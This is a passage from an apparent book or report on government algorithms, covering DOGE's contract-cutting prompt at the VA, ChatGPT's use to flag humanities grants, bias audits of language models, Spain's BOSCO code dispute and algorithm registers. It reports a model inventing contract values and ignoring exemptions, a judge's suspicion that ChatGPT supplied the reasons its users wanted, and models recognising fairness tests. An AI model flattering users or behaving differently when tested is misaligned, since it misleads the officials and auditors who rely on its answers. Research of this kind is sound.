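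A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing another model to choose existing claims for its Targeted Case Reviews. Staff would again make all the decisions. These reviews already use data-based rules to find claims at higher risk of error. In 2024–25, staff found something wrong in 20 per cent of the claims they reviewed, compared with 24 per cent in a random sample. DWP told the NAO the figures were not directly comparable because the reviews target larger errors, while the random sample counts any error of 10 pence or more.

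## A language model that reviewed US veterans' contracts

A language model takes much less preparation than the DWP's fraud model did. An agency can write instructions in ordinary English, called a prompt, instead of collecting past cases and choosing a label. In March 2025 an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting unit, wrote a prompt to find contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. The VA runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, and it pays contractors for work ranging from nursing home care to boiler maintenance.

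In June of that year, ProPublica reported that the tool had labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", meaning that the VA could do without them. Because the tool assessed contracts rather than people, its errors were not bias against a group. At another agency, however, an even shorter DOGE prompt contributed to what a court found to be unlawful discrimination.

### What the model saw and what it had to decide

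An executive order in February had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The engineer, Sahil Lavingia, had no experience in government or health care. He started on 17 March and finished a first version the next day, using AI to help write the code. In *DOGE Days*, Lavingia describes a simple script that extracted the text of each contract, used a language model to flag contracts that could be cancelled, and put them in a spreadsheet.

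The model processed each contract twice. On the first pass it extracted ten details, including the supplier, a description of the service and the total value. On the second it classified the contract as munchable or not. Both times the script gave the model only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words, which in these contracts contain little more than a summary.

Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a republication of ProPublica's analysis, includes the wording of the prompt, which ranked services by their distance from the patient. The model was to spare level 0, which was direct care such as a bedside nurse, and level 1, which was "necessary consultants that can't be insourced". Anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care" was munchable, as were services that the VA's own employees could easily take over and anything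 related to "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI).

The model's instructions then gave long lists. One exempted audits and compliance reviews, another named "soft services" to cut, such as data management, and a third named jobs for in-house staff, such as call centres and basic IT support. For maintenance contracts, the model also had to consider whether the price looked reasonable, though it had no other prices to compare it with. Waldo Jaquith, who once oversaw IT contracting at the Treasury, told ProPublica that even a person would find this hard.

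### Bad instructions and bad answers

Comparing the model with a careful clerk given the same pages and prompt helps separate its mistakes from Lavingia's. The model flagged internet service for VA offices on the grounds that it was several layers removed from patients and staff could probably provide it themselves. The clerk might well have done the same. Another line of the prompt protected IT infrastructure "directly supporting patient care", but nothing explained whether an office's internet connection qualified.

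The prompt contradicted itself in places, so no model could have followed all of its instructions. For example, it protected the maintenance of critical medical equipment but listed "healthcare technology management", the usual American term for looking after a hospital's medical equipment, as a soft service to cut.

The prompt also left out what the VA's staff knew about their own department, such as which contracts federal law requires. The model marked a core part of the VA's own purchasing system as munchable. It flagged more than 500 contracts because employees could supposedly do the work, while the VA had a hiring freeze. Lavingia acknowledged to ProPublica that outside firms might do some of these jobs better.

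Lavingia revised the prompt after seeing results. In a passage headed "clarifications based on past analysis errors", he told the model to flag more kinds of contract, but ProPublica found no correction for contracts the model had flagged wrongly. Lavingia thought a colleague had probably complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. This was like lowering the threshold on a risk score, except that there was no number to measure the change.

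Sometimes one flaw hid another. The prompt never defined DEI, which could have led the model to flag many kinds of contracts. But it flagged very few as DEI, probably because the first pages of a contract rarely mention the subject.

Lavingia and the model were both responsible for the error on a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients. On the first pass, the model found none of the ten details. On the second, it assumed that the contract was for administrative or support services and labeled it "munchable". The clerk would have asked for the rest of the document, which described the lifts as critical safety devices. Lavingia had cut off the text, and his prompt allowed the answer "Not found" only on the first pass. But the model treated missing information as a reason to cancel, which the prompt didn't require.

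Other errors came more clearly from the model itself. It flagged many audit and compliance contracts that the prompt had explicitly exempted. It also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. These invented values total about $37 billion, roughly twenty times the value the VA gave for its announced cancellations. ProPublica traced some wrong values to outdated versions of contracts and to unrelated numbers on the page, but neither easily explains why the same figure appeared about 1,100 times.

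Lavingia could have avoided the problem by taking the values from a public database such as USASpending. Sorting the spreadsheet by value would also have exposed it.

He told ProPublica that he lacked time and proper tools, and that he had to use an older OpenAI model because the VA already had a contract for it. OpenAI's models at the time could accept more than 50 times as much text. A better model would probably have made fewer mistakes about contract values and exemptions, and could have processed whole contracts. But "necessary" would still have been undefined, and a better model might have followed the bad instructions more closely.

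### How many cancellations came from the tool

The VA has said it cancelled nearly 600 contracts, but the tool cannot have selected most of them. According to a letter from two senators on the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs (2025), the VA announced 585 cancellations on 3 March, after a leaked list had named more than 870. Lavingia wrote the tool two weeks after the announcement. The VA attributed the March cuts to a "deliberative, multi-level review", according to Washington Technology's *Democrats raise alarm over AI-driven contract cuts at VA* (2025).

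Democratic staff on the Senate committee later counted 655 cancelled contracts, ProPublica reported. ProPublica found at least two dozen cancelled contracts on the tool's list, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments. The VA has not explained why it cancelled each contract, so this overlap does not show that the tool led to the cancellations. The small number could mean that reviewers rejected most of the list, or that they had not finished reviewing it by June.

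Both the VA and Lavingia say employees reviewed every contract on the list before the department cancelled any. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says", Lavingia told ProPublica. The VA's spokesman called the exercise a "commonsense precedent" and described careful reviews by the staff responsible for each contract, by contracting officials and by senior leaders.

Many VA employees, however, told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. In earlier rounds of cuts, staff sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one email limited them to 255 characters. Those rounds took place before Lavingia arrived, so staff may not have reviewed his list in the same way.

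Lavingia said VA staff fixed the incorrect contract values. These were the easiest errors to catch, since anyone could look up the right figure. To save the ceiling lift contract, a reviewer had to know what it was for, but the tool's summary read "not found".

### An open prompt and a closed process

In late March Lavingia published a version of the code online, with the approval of Elon Musk, who then ran DOGE. The prompt was public for more than two months before ProPublica's articles appeared, and some contractors wrote to Lavingia to ask how to keep their contracts. An expert on government purchasing could find the gaps in the prompt by reading it, whereas understanding Rotterdam's model file required statistical training. ProPublica showed the prompt to half a dozen experts in AI and procurement, all of whom said it was flawed.

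Reporters could not have learned about the $34 million contracts or the ceiling lifts from the prompt alone. They needed the results, which a source gave them along with the code. The VA kept its decisions from Congress too. In May it sent a list of more than 445 terminated contracts, which the senators said was "riddled with errors and inaccuracies". In June they asked the VA's inspector general to investigate, including whether the use of AI had broken any rules. Those would presumably include the federal rules on AI that affects people's rights.

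By then DOGE had dismissed Lavingia, after he gave a magazine interview about his work. He says he had already installed a more finished version of the tool in the VA's cloud. The department declined to tell ProPublica whether it would keep using it.

### One question about 1,400 grants

DOGE employee Justin Fox gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds research and culture. For each one, he asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to start with yes or no and give a reason in under 120 characters. In April 2025, DOGE terminated more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million, using lists that combined ChatGPT's answers with ratings by the agency's staff.

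The grant holders sued. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge McMahon (2026) found that Fox had not defined DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted it. ChatGPT had answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city governments, and for a plan to digitise old medical books with movable flaps. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT was supplying the reasons its users seemed to want. McMahon cites no test of this, and the words "at all" may be enough to explain the answers, since almost any humanities project relates to diversity in some way.

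Judge McMahon ruled that the terminations violated free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants* reported that the judge also rejected an attempt to separate the government from the software, calling ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument".

Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, whose name was on the termination letters, testified that he had not known about the use of ChatGPT. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. The prompt emerged only after McMahon ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents.

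But McDonald did not need to know about ChatGPT to see that some of the reasons were nonsense. He asked DOGE to spare grants whose stated reason showed no connection to DEI, and Fox and a colleague refused. His review caught these errors, but he had no power to correct them.

### Testing a language model for bias

Journalists tested Rotterdam's model by changing one input, such as sex, and running the same records again. A social worker's note has no separate input for sex but may reveal it through a name, a pronoun or an illness, so a tester has to rewrite the whole note without changing anything else it says about the person.

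In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) tested language models on real notes about older people from a London council, pairing each note with a copy that changed the person's sex. Some British and American care services already use language models to summarise such records. Rickman excluded notes that would make no sense with the sex changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and used the language model Llama 3 to rewrite the rest. A program then checked that both versions had the same number of sentences and words. This left 617 pairs, which four models summarised at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

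The summaries by Gemma, a Google model from 2024, differed most between men and women. They described men as "disabled" 18 times and women once. They used "complex", often of a medical history, 167 times for men and 105 times for women. In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". Llama 3, from Meta, showed no significant differences, though it had also prepared the notes, which might have helped it.

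Gemma's summaries were more negative about men, but this difference could harm women. Councils allocate care according to need, so a woman whose illnesses are played down could receive less help. The study did not measure any care decisions, and both models are now old. Rickman discarded one program for rating the tone of a text because it rated identical notes differently for men and women, and the ratings from the remaining two hardly agreed.

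The measured bias can also depend on whether a model rates cases or ranks them. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 models on 600 invented appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education, using names to signal race and sex. When the models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, and Asian claimants 0.05 points higher. When the models ranked appeals side by side, Asian claimants came 0.067 places lower than white claimants. These effects are tiny, but auditors who each used only one format could have reported opposite directions of bias for Asian claimants.

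Lukk also had the models divide $10,000 among claimants. When the appeals were identical except for names suggesting different races, a typical model split the money equally every time. When the appeals also described different situations, which made the test less obvious, the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Part of that rise may be noise, because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, so random differences did not cancel out.

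Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using 40,726 requests to five newer models, but did not find it. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a clear difference. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any demographic effect they measured.

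The models described obvious tests as tests of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. But they ranked otherwise identical applications equally in every case, even when the only difference was a hobby, which complicates the idea that models hide a bias when they recognise a test. An agency that submits the same application under two names will therefore probably get a tie, and learn little about how the model treats real applications, which are never identical.

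Bias can also vary with language. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, a 2026 audit of 11 models, found bias mainly when an incident's seriousness was unclear. Gender bias was much stronger in Mandarin Chinese and racial bias was stronger in English, so an agency that serves people in several languages cannot rely on tests in only one.

Finally, the model may change after the test. Companies regularly update the model behind a product name, so an agency that rents a language model could test it in January and be using a different one by June, even if its prompt stays the same. For this reason, Lukk used dated versions where the companies offered them. Rotterdam's model changed only when the city retrained it.

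## The case for secrecy, and Spain's ruling on source code

Lavingia put his prompt for the veterans' contracts online within weeks of writing it. Agencies that score people rarely do the same. Rotterdam handed over its model file only when it faced possible court action, and the UK benefits department withheld 17 fields from the public record of its fraud model. Some of the reasons for secrecy are good. In Spain, three courts considered several of them over seven years in a dispute about one fairly simple program.

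### Why agencies keep systems secret

Agencies often argue that people would game a published system by changing whatever it measures. Suppose a tax office audits everyone who claims more than €5,000 in business expenses. Once cheats know the limit, they claim €4,900. The office then audits honest people with large expenses and misses the cheats. In this case, secrecy would protect honest taxpayers as well as the treasury.

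Companies worry that they may not recover the cost of spending years on a face-matching algorithm if competitors can copy it. If every sale to a police force required publishing the code, the best firms might stop selling to the police.

Programs that check benefit claims also connect to databases of incomes, disabilities and family circumstances. An attacker with the code can search it for flaws that the agency has missed. The training data for a machine-learning model describe real people, and deleting their names may not make them anonymous. Rotterdam's model used 315 inputs per person, and a neighbour might recognise someone from a combination of those details.

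Taking these risks also achieves little if nobody can understand what the agency publishes. For example, few benefit recipients in Rotterdam would have learned much from reading 500 decision trees.

Joshua Kroll and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, went further in the 2017 law review article "Accountable Algorithms", arguing that disclosing source code, the instructions that programmers write, is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a decision process is fair. It is not sufficient because even experts may be unable to predict from the code how a program will treat every case, and outsiders cannot tell whether the agency really runs the version it published. With machine learning, much of the program's behaviour comes from the data, as in Rotterdam.

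They argue that disclosure is often unnecessary because an agency can prove some facts about a program while keeping it secret. Before using a rule, the agency publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string of characters that fixes the rule without revealing it, like a sealed envelope. After each decision, it issues a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the committed rule, applied to the applicant's data, gives that result, without revealing anything else. Applicants would then know that the agency had used the same rule for everyone and had not changed it afterwards.

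Such proofs protect people from arbitrary treatment better than from bad rules. DUO could have proved that it scored every student with the same points table, but the table would have been just as biased. An agency can also prove that a rule has a particular property, but only if someone has thought to ask for it.

### How BOSCO decides who gets a discount

Households in Spain that struggle with their electricity bills can get a discount called the *bono social*. It takes 35 per cent off the energy charge for vulnerable customers and 50 per cent for severely vulnerable ones, according to the Supreme Court judgment that settled the source code dispute, Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025). The law requires most applicants to have an income below a limit that depends on the size of the household and is higher for some groups, such as disabled people and single parents. Large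 families qualify whatever their income, as do retired people on the minimum pension.

Customers apply to their electricity supplier, which enters the household's details into BOSCO, a program the energy ministry introduced in November 2017. BOSCO checks the details against government records, including tax and social security data, and reports whether the customer meets the requirements. The supplier has to follow the result but does not see the customer's confidential data or any reasons for it. This protects the customer's privacy but prevents the supplier's staff from noticing mistakes.

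Civio, a Spanish foundation that investigates public bodies, found that BOSCO refused the discount to widows who were entitled to it. The program also made large families give consent that the law did not require. BOSCO follows fixed instructions and does not learn from past cases, so the errors probably arose when somebody turned the legal rules into code. Refusing eligible widows may also be sex discrimination, but the courts dealt only with access to the code.

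### Seven years of refusals

In September 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, the results of its tests, its source code and anything else that would explain how it worked. The ministry did not answer, which counts as a refusal in Spain, and Civio complained to the Transparency Council, the body that handles such disputes.

In February 2019, the council rejected the ministry's appeal to national and public security because the ministry had barely argued the point. It also rejected the claim that disclosure would endanger personal data, since a program's specification contains no information about applicants. But it accepted that intellectual property protected the source code. The ministry then gave Civio two documents, one describing what BOSCO does and the other listing situations an applicant might be in and how the program should respond to each.

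Civio's accounts differ on when it found the errors. *Spanish court rejects opening code for automated public decisions* (2022) says the foundation noticed them in the program's results before it asked for the code, while *Towards transparency of automated decisions* dates their publication to 2019. Either way, Civio found them without the code, as Kroll and colleagues would have expected. However, neither the results nor the two documents could show whether BOSCO contained other errors, and Civio went to court for the source code.

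A judge dismissed the case in December 2021, reasoning that a public authority grants or refuses the discount and BOSCO is only a tool. An applicant could challenge a refusal, and a court could then check whether they met the legal requirements. The judge added that when BOSCO could not complete a check, officials asked the applicant for documents. But the ministerial order, as the Supreme Court later quoted it, requires the supplier to reject such applications.

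The right to challenge a refusal helps people who suspect a mistake. A widow who learns only that she does not meet the requirements may well assume her income is too high. Even if she appeals and wins, the program will keep refusing other widows until someone connects the cases.

The government's other main argument was security. The head of information technology at the ministry that ran BOSCO warned that an attacker could study the code for a "zero-day" vulnerability, a flaw unknown to those responsible for the system. Because the ministry's staff would not recognise the attack or have a patch ready, the attacker would have time to read or alter data on applicants' incomes, disabilities or experience of gender-based violence, or to use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The National Court found this argument conclusive and rejected Civio's appeal in April 2024.

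The danger to applicants was serious, but part of the argument concerned flaws in other companies' operating systems and supporting software, which BOSCO's code would not reveal. Civio had also proposed releasing only the part of the code that decides who qualifies. The first judge refused to consider this because Civio had asked too late. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) replied that Spanish law requires agencies to release whatever part they safely can, and that the government had never explained why it could not do so here.

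### How the Supreme Court weighed the objections

The Supreme Court heard the case in July 2025, after the Transparency Council had stopped opposing Civio. In its judgment of 11 September, the court agreed with the government on several points. It held that BOSCO was a computer program protected by copyright, and rejected Civio's argument that it was a legal rule, which copyright would not protect. It also held that the government could raise objections in court that the council had not accepted.

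Under Spain's transparency law, even when an objection to disclosure is valid, the agency has to show what harm disclosure would do, and the court must weigh that harm against the public interest in the particular case. The Tribunal Supremo held that the risk of someone using the code without permission was not enough by itself to deny access.

The public's interest in checking how the state grants a social right to people in need favoured disclosure. The lower courts had called BOSCO a tool, but the Supreme Court found that it automatically determined who got the discount, because suppliers simply passed on its result. Spain's data protection agency had reached a similar conclusion in November 2024. The lack of reasons in refusals also counted in favour of disclosure, since people could not tell how the program had reached its decision.

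The court accepted that releasing code can create security risks, but added that agencies can usually foresee these risks and design their programs to withstand them. On this view, an agency cannot rely on secrecy indefinitely to protect a weak program. That is a reasonable rule for new systems, though an agency with an old one may need time to repair it before publishing the code.

The court ordered the government to give Civio the source code. According to Civio (2025), neither national security nor intellectual property can absolutely limit the right to public information. The court said that automated decisions "may require" access to the code and that each case must be weighed separately, so the judgment does not require every agency to publish all its code. A court could rule differently on a fraud model, because the same law also protects the state's inspection work and a public list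 of warning signs might help people avoid inspection. BOSCO had no such signs to hide, because its criteria were already published in law.

At the end of 2025 the government had still not handed over the code, and Civio made enforcing the judgment one of its goals for 2026. Civio had earlier counted more than a thousand decisions telling public bodies to release information that they did not follow, including 324 involving central government. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026), an August account of Civio's follow-up work, describes preparations for new requests about algorithms in social security and public employment services but does not report any release of BOSCO's code. The technical documents Civio has put online are the two it obtained after the council's decision.

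### When people can really game a system

BOSCO's applicants could hardly have gamed it by reading the code, because the program takes their income from tax records. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that gaming is a serious risk only when four conditions hold:

1. The system relies on imperfect stand-ins for what the agency wants to know.
2. The disclosure concerns something that people can change.
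3. Changing it costs them less than they gain.
4. The change makes them look more deserving without making them so.

DUO's points table shows how much this depends on the input. A student who pretended to have moved out needed a false address, and DUO gave fewer points for addresses further from the parents' home. Write p for the chance of a check at the first address, q for the chance at another, L for what the student loses if caught, and c for the cost of switching. Then:

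gain from gaming = (p − q) × L − c

Suppose the chance of a check is 20 per cent at a friend's flat nearby and 5 per cent at a cousin's flat 60 kilometres away. If a caught student loses €2,000 and switching to the cousin's flat costs €50, the expected gain from switching is 0.15 × 2,000 − 50 = €250. A cheat whose cousin was willing to help would therefore benefit from knowing the rule. A student who really moved 60 kilometres away would also get a lower score, but would not be gaming the system, because that student would be entitled to the larger grant.

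Age was another of DUO's criteria, and students cannot change their age. Publishing the points for age would therefore give cheats almost nothing to use, provided the agency checks dates of birth. Fraudsters who invent people to claim British benefit advances can choose any date of birth.

There is little sign that students gamed DUO's rule on a large scale. Its criteria had been public for years in letters to parliament, yet DUO's random samples found few students misusing the grant. Few students may have read those letters, though, and they might have gamed a widely known rule more often. Uber's drivers learned to game the company's system by sharing tips online, and Uber kept changing it to close the loopholes.

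Models with hundreds of inputs should be harder to game, because a change that lowers one person's score may raise another's. Knowing the inputs would therefore have been of limited use to someone trying to cheat in Rotterdam.

### Agencies as agents of the public

Cofone and Strandburg add a reason to distrust agencies' own estimates of these risks. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal, but knows more about the work and has its own interests. A garage, for example, may replace car parts that still work. Agencies similarly act for the public, which sees their decisions but not how they made them.

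An agency may therefore put too little effort into a system's accuracy, or concentrate on the mistakes that could embarrass it. Officials will face more criticism for releasing a defendant who then reoffends than for detaining someone needlessly. Replacing them with an algorithm does not remove this incentive, because somebody still chooses what the algorithm should predict and which errors matter.

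The same interests affect what the agency discloses, because publication may expose it to lawsuits and criticism while most of the benefits go to other people. Even honest officials are therefore likely to overestimate the danger of gaming and undervalue outside scrutiny. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that agencies should not decide alone what to keep secret.

They are most sceptical of the trade-secret argument. When a government builds its own program, the public has already paid for the innovation, and when it orders a custom-made one, it can include the cost of the innovation in the contract. The argument is stronger for a finished commercial product, such as the Cognitec algorithm that British police use. By this reasoning, Spain's ministry had a weak case, since it had developed BOSCO itself and had no sales to lose.

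Complexity is also partly a choice. Amsterdam chose a type of model that people could read, and Cofone and Strandburg note that such models often lose little accuracy. Even when a model is hard to read, an agency can say what the model predicts and describe its training data.

Principal-agent theory fits some of these cases better than others. British police chiefs knew about the bias in their facial recognition searches long before the public did, whereas the IRS had not looked for a racial gap and so had no finding to hide. The theory can still explain the IRS's failure to look as too little effort, but publishing what the agency knew would not have exposed the gap.

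### Disclosure in stages

Cofone and Strandburg propose that an agency first disclose its system's error profile, meaning how often the system makes each kind of mistake in each group. This would reveal neither trade secrets nor ways to cheat. A large difference between groups, or a strong tilt towards one kind of mistake, would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, and the agency would have to explain the pattern or release more.

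Mrs Demir's imaginary city, for example, estimates these figures by investigating a random sample of claims as well as the flagged ones.

| | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| All claimants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrongful claims | 400 | 100 |
| Wrongful claims missed | 160 (40%) | 35 (35%) |
| Correct claims flagged | 304 (4%) | 228 (12%) |

Honest claimants born abroad are three times as likely as other honest claimants to be flagged. They are a fifth of honest claimants but receive 43 per cent of the mistaken flags. The base rate is 5 per cent in both groups, so it cannot explain the gap, as different base rates partly could in Amsterdam. Neither a cheat nor a rival software company could learn anything useful from the table.

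The city now has to justify the difference. It might show that every model without that difference misses far more wrongful claims. If it answers only that the model is confidential, the presumption stands and the city must disclose more. Different people need different information, so the city could divide it as follows.

| Who | What they see at first | What they see if the city cannot explain the gap |
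|---|---|---|
| The public, including rival companies | The error rates | The label, a description of the training data, and the inputs that people cannot cheaply change |
| Mrs Demir | The error rates | Also the facts about her that raised her score |
| An independent auditor | The error rates | Also the code, the threshold and the training data, under a duty of confidentiality |

The public would learn that the label is "overpayment found" and could object that it includes honest mistakes. Mrs Demir would learn that having two employers raised her score. She could correct the number if it was wrong, and if she tried to hide an employer, her wage records would still show the job. The auditor could test whether a different label would reduce the gap. Claimants' records and the company's code would stay off the internet.

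The plan depends on measurements that many agencies do not have, such as error rates by ethnicity. A duty to disclose error rates would therefore have to include a duty to measure them. Somebody would also have to decide which measure triggers the next stage, since different measures can give conflicting results, as they did for DUO's home visits.

Cofone and Strandburg assume that disclosure to the public or an oversight body leads to accountability, but acknowledge that achieving this is a separate, difficult problem. The police chiefs already had their error rates and still lowered the threshold. Under staged disclosure, however, the data regulator and the public would also have had those figures in 2024 and could have objected then.

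The first stage would also have suited BOSCO. The ministry could have taken a random sample of refusals, had officials check each one by hand against the law, and published the percentage that were wrong for widows, large families and everyone else. This would not have required releasing any source code or applicants' names.

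## Registers, inventories and impact assessments

Under Cofone and Strandburg's plan, an agency would start by publishing how often its system makes each kind of mistake in each group. Governments that have adopted disclosure rules mostly ask for a description of the system, which is easier to produce. An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithms a government uses, with a description of each. American agencies call theirs inventories. Some rules also require an impact assessment, usually before an agency starts using a system.

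Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city algorithm registers in September 2020, according to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026), which cites a 2024 survey that counted 69 registers and similar lists worldwide. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) found that only 18 per cent of 135 countries, or about 24, required disclosure of government algorithms, while 58 per cent had some kind of framework on AI transparency in general.

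A researcher in each country answered the index's survey of up to 382 questions about policies and what the government had done to carry them out. The 18 per cent figure counts countries with rules, including those whose agencies ignore them. It may also leave out governments that publish a register without a rule requiring one. The index's evidence ends in September 2025, two months before Canada released its first federal register.

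### What agencies have to do

The Dutch national register opened in December 2022. Its standard form has sections on general information, responsible use and how the algorithm works. Agencies may register a system before they start using it but do not have to. Peljto and colleagues still classed the standard as voluntary in 2026.

The British government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021. Public bodies fill in a template explaining how and why they use an algorithmic tool, and the government posts the record online. Peljto and colleagues write that publication became mandatory in 2024, while *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, gives 2025. The dates may refer to different stages, since the requirement now covers both central government departments and their attached public bodies.

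Canada relies more on assessment. Since 2019 its Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal agencies to complete a questionnaire about each automated decision system. The questions include whether it affects access to services, whether it uses sensitive personal data and whether people can challenge the outcome. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) explains that each answer receives a weighted score, and that the total places the system at one of four impact levels. The level determines which safeguards the agency must provide.

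A system with up to 25 per cent of the possible risk points is at level I, and each further 25 per cent moves it up a level. Separate questions cover the safeguards the agency already has. If the agency earns at least 80 per cent of those points, it can take 15 per cent off the system's risk score. For example, a system that scores 55 per cent for risk is at level III, where a person must make the final decision in each case. With enough points for safeguards, the score falls to 0.85 × 55 = 47 per cent, which is level II, where the system may decide alone. The agency answers both sets of questions itself, so a generous account of its existing safeguards can reduce the number it has to add.

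In the United States, a 2020 executive order from President Trump's first term introduced annual AI inventories, and Congress later made them law. Stricter rules apply to "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Agencies must test such systems before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor for harm and offer a way to appeal. They had until 3 April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the system.

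Current American rules require less assessment of bias than the previous ones. The Biden administration's 2024 memo explicitly required agencies to assess differences in performance between demographic groups. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the 2025 guidance does not repeat this requirement, although impact assessments must still include data on protected groups.

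The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires both a register and an impact assessment. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that help decide who receives or loses public benefits. Public authorities will have to register their use of such systems in an EU database, assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, and send the results to a national regulator. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

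| Rules | Main duty | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch register | None while entry is voluntary | No one |
| UK recording standard | Publish a record of each tool in scope | Central government, as a matter of its own policy |
| Canadian directive | Complete a scored assessment | The Treasury Board Secretariat, which oversees federal administration |
| US inventory and high-impact rules | List AI uses every year and add safeguards to high-impact ones | The White House budget office (OMB) |
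| EU AI Act | Register high-risk uses and assess their effects on rights | National regulators, once the duties apply |

Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section of the EU database that the public cannot see. The Act's definition of AI may also leave out very simple systems. Peljto and colleagues note that the Commission's guidelines name linear and logistic regression, two standard statistical methods, as examples of methods that do not count as AI. A rule as simple as DUO's points table might therefore never appear in the database.

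### Missing entries and empty fields

When Nieuwenhuizen studied the Dutch national register, more than half of municipalities had registered nothing, and only 5 per cent of the entries included a fundamental rights assessment. Peljto and colleagues cite these findings from a 2024 publication, and the numbers may have changed since. It is unlikely that more than half of municipalities had little to register, although some small ones may have.

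An agency can also fill in the Dutch form correctly and reveal very little. The form has no separate field for training data, only a general one headed "Gegevens" ("Data"). Mrs Demir's city could enter "income, address and employment records" there. Readers would not learn that inspectors had gathered the old files mostly in immigrant neighbourhoods, or that the label "overpayment found" included honest mistakes. A standard developed by nine European cities is better because it has a required field for training data and an optional one for bias in the data, but using the standard is voluntary.

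The UK government promised to publish records by the end of 2025 for every in-scope tool that its departments had identified by March of that year. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that the government kept this promise and that 125 records are now online. The promise did not cover the public bodies attached to the departments, and it depended on departments identifying their own tools. An outsider cannot easily count the missing records, because the register is the most complete public list of tools. Records can also be late and incomplete. The record for the benefit advances model appeared more than three years after routine use began, with 17 fields withheld.

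Canada's register lists 409 systems from 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies. For *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read every entry. They counted the answers in the structured fields, then coded the descriptions for information about the algorithm, the organisation around it and the judgement of the staff who use it. One researcher did the first coding and discussed it with the other three. They did not measure agreement between independent coders, so the percentages are firmer evidence than the interpretations.

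About 86 per cent of the systems serve internal purposes, such as searching documents or drafting text. Roughly a quarter of the entries, about 100, do not specify what data the system uses. The entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures. Many describe tasks in which errors are inevitable, such as classifying documents, without mentioning this risk. Das and colleagues conclude that the register presents AI as a set of reliable tools rather than as decisions that people might want to contest, and offers "visibility without contestability".

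The form's design partly explains this. Its fields cover matters such as a system's users, developer, capabilities, data sources and results. An official may fill them all in carefully without having to report how often the system is wrong. Das and colleagues examined the register, not the systems themselves, so an entry that omits staff training does not prove that staff had none.

Germany has no federal register. Peljto and colleagues turned a 2025 proposal for one into a checklist and used it to assess the two main existing platforms, Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten and Plattform Lernende Systeme. They found several gaps, especially in the documentation of training data and in risk assessments. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because neither platform was set up as a comprehensive transparency register. In May 2026, only two-thirds of the systems listed on Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten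 were in operation, so someone looking for algorithms that might affect them would also have to read about many that were not in use.

American inventories have had more outside checking. In 2023 the GAO examined inventories from 20 agencies and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. Two agencies had listed uses that they later decided were not AI. Reporting then grew quickly, and the Federation of American Scientists counted more than 1,700 uses across the federal government in 2024. But according to EconoTimes, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) found 66 uses that the department had left off its public inventory without a formal justification.

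### What visa applicants could learn

Canada's immigration department uses a system called Advanced Analytics Triage to rank applications for temporary resident visas by risk. The ranking affects how officers process them. The department says that an officer, not the software, makes every refusal. It has published its impact assessment for the system, along with a peer review by the National Research Council, a government research body.

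In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das and colleagues compared these documents with what applicants wrote about the visa process on Reddit. The documents emphasise transparency, procedural safeguards and limited effects. The applicants could not tell how officers or software had judged them, and tried to work it out by comparing their cases with other people's.

Suppose Ms Okafor applies from Lagos for a visa to visit Toronto, and the department refuses her. She can learn from the published assessment that software sorts applications by risk and that the government has considered the dangers, but not how the software ranked her application or whether the ranking influenced the officer who read it. Even a perfect assessment would not include this information, because it describes the system as a whole, so she needs the reasons for the decision in her own case.

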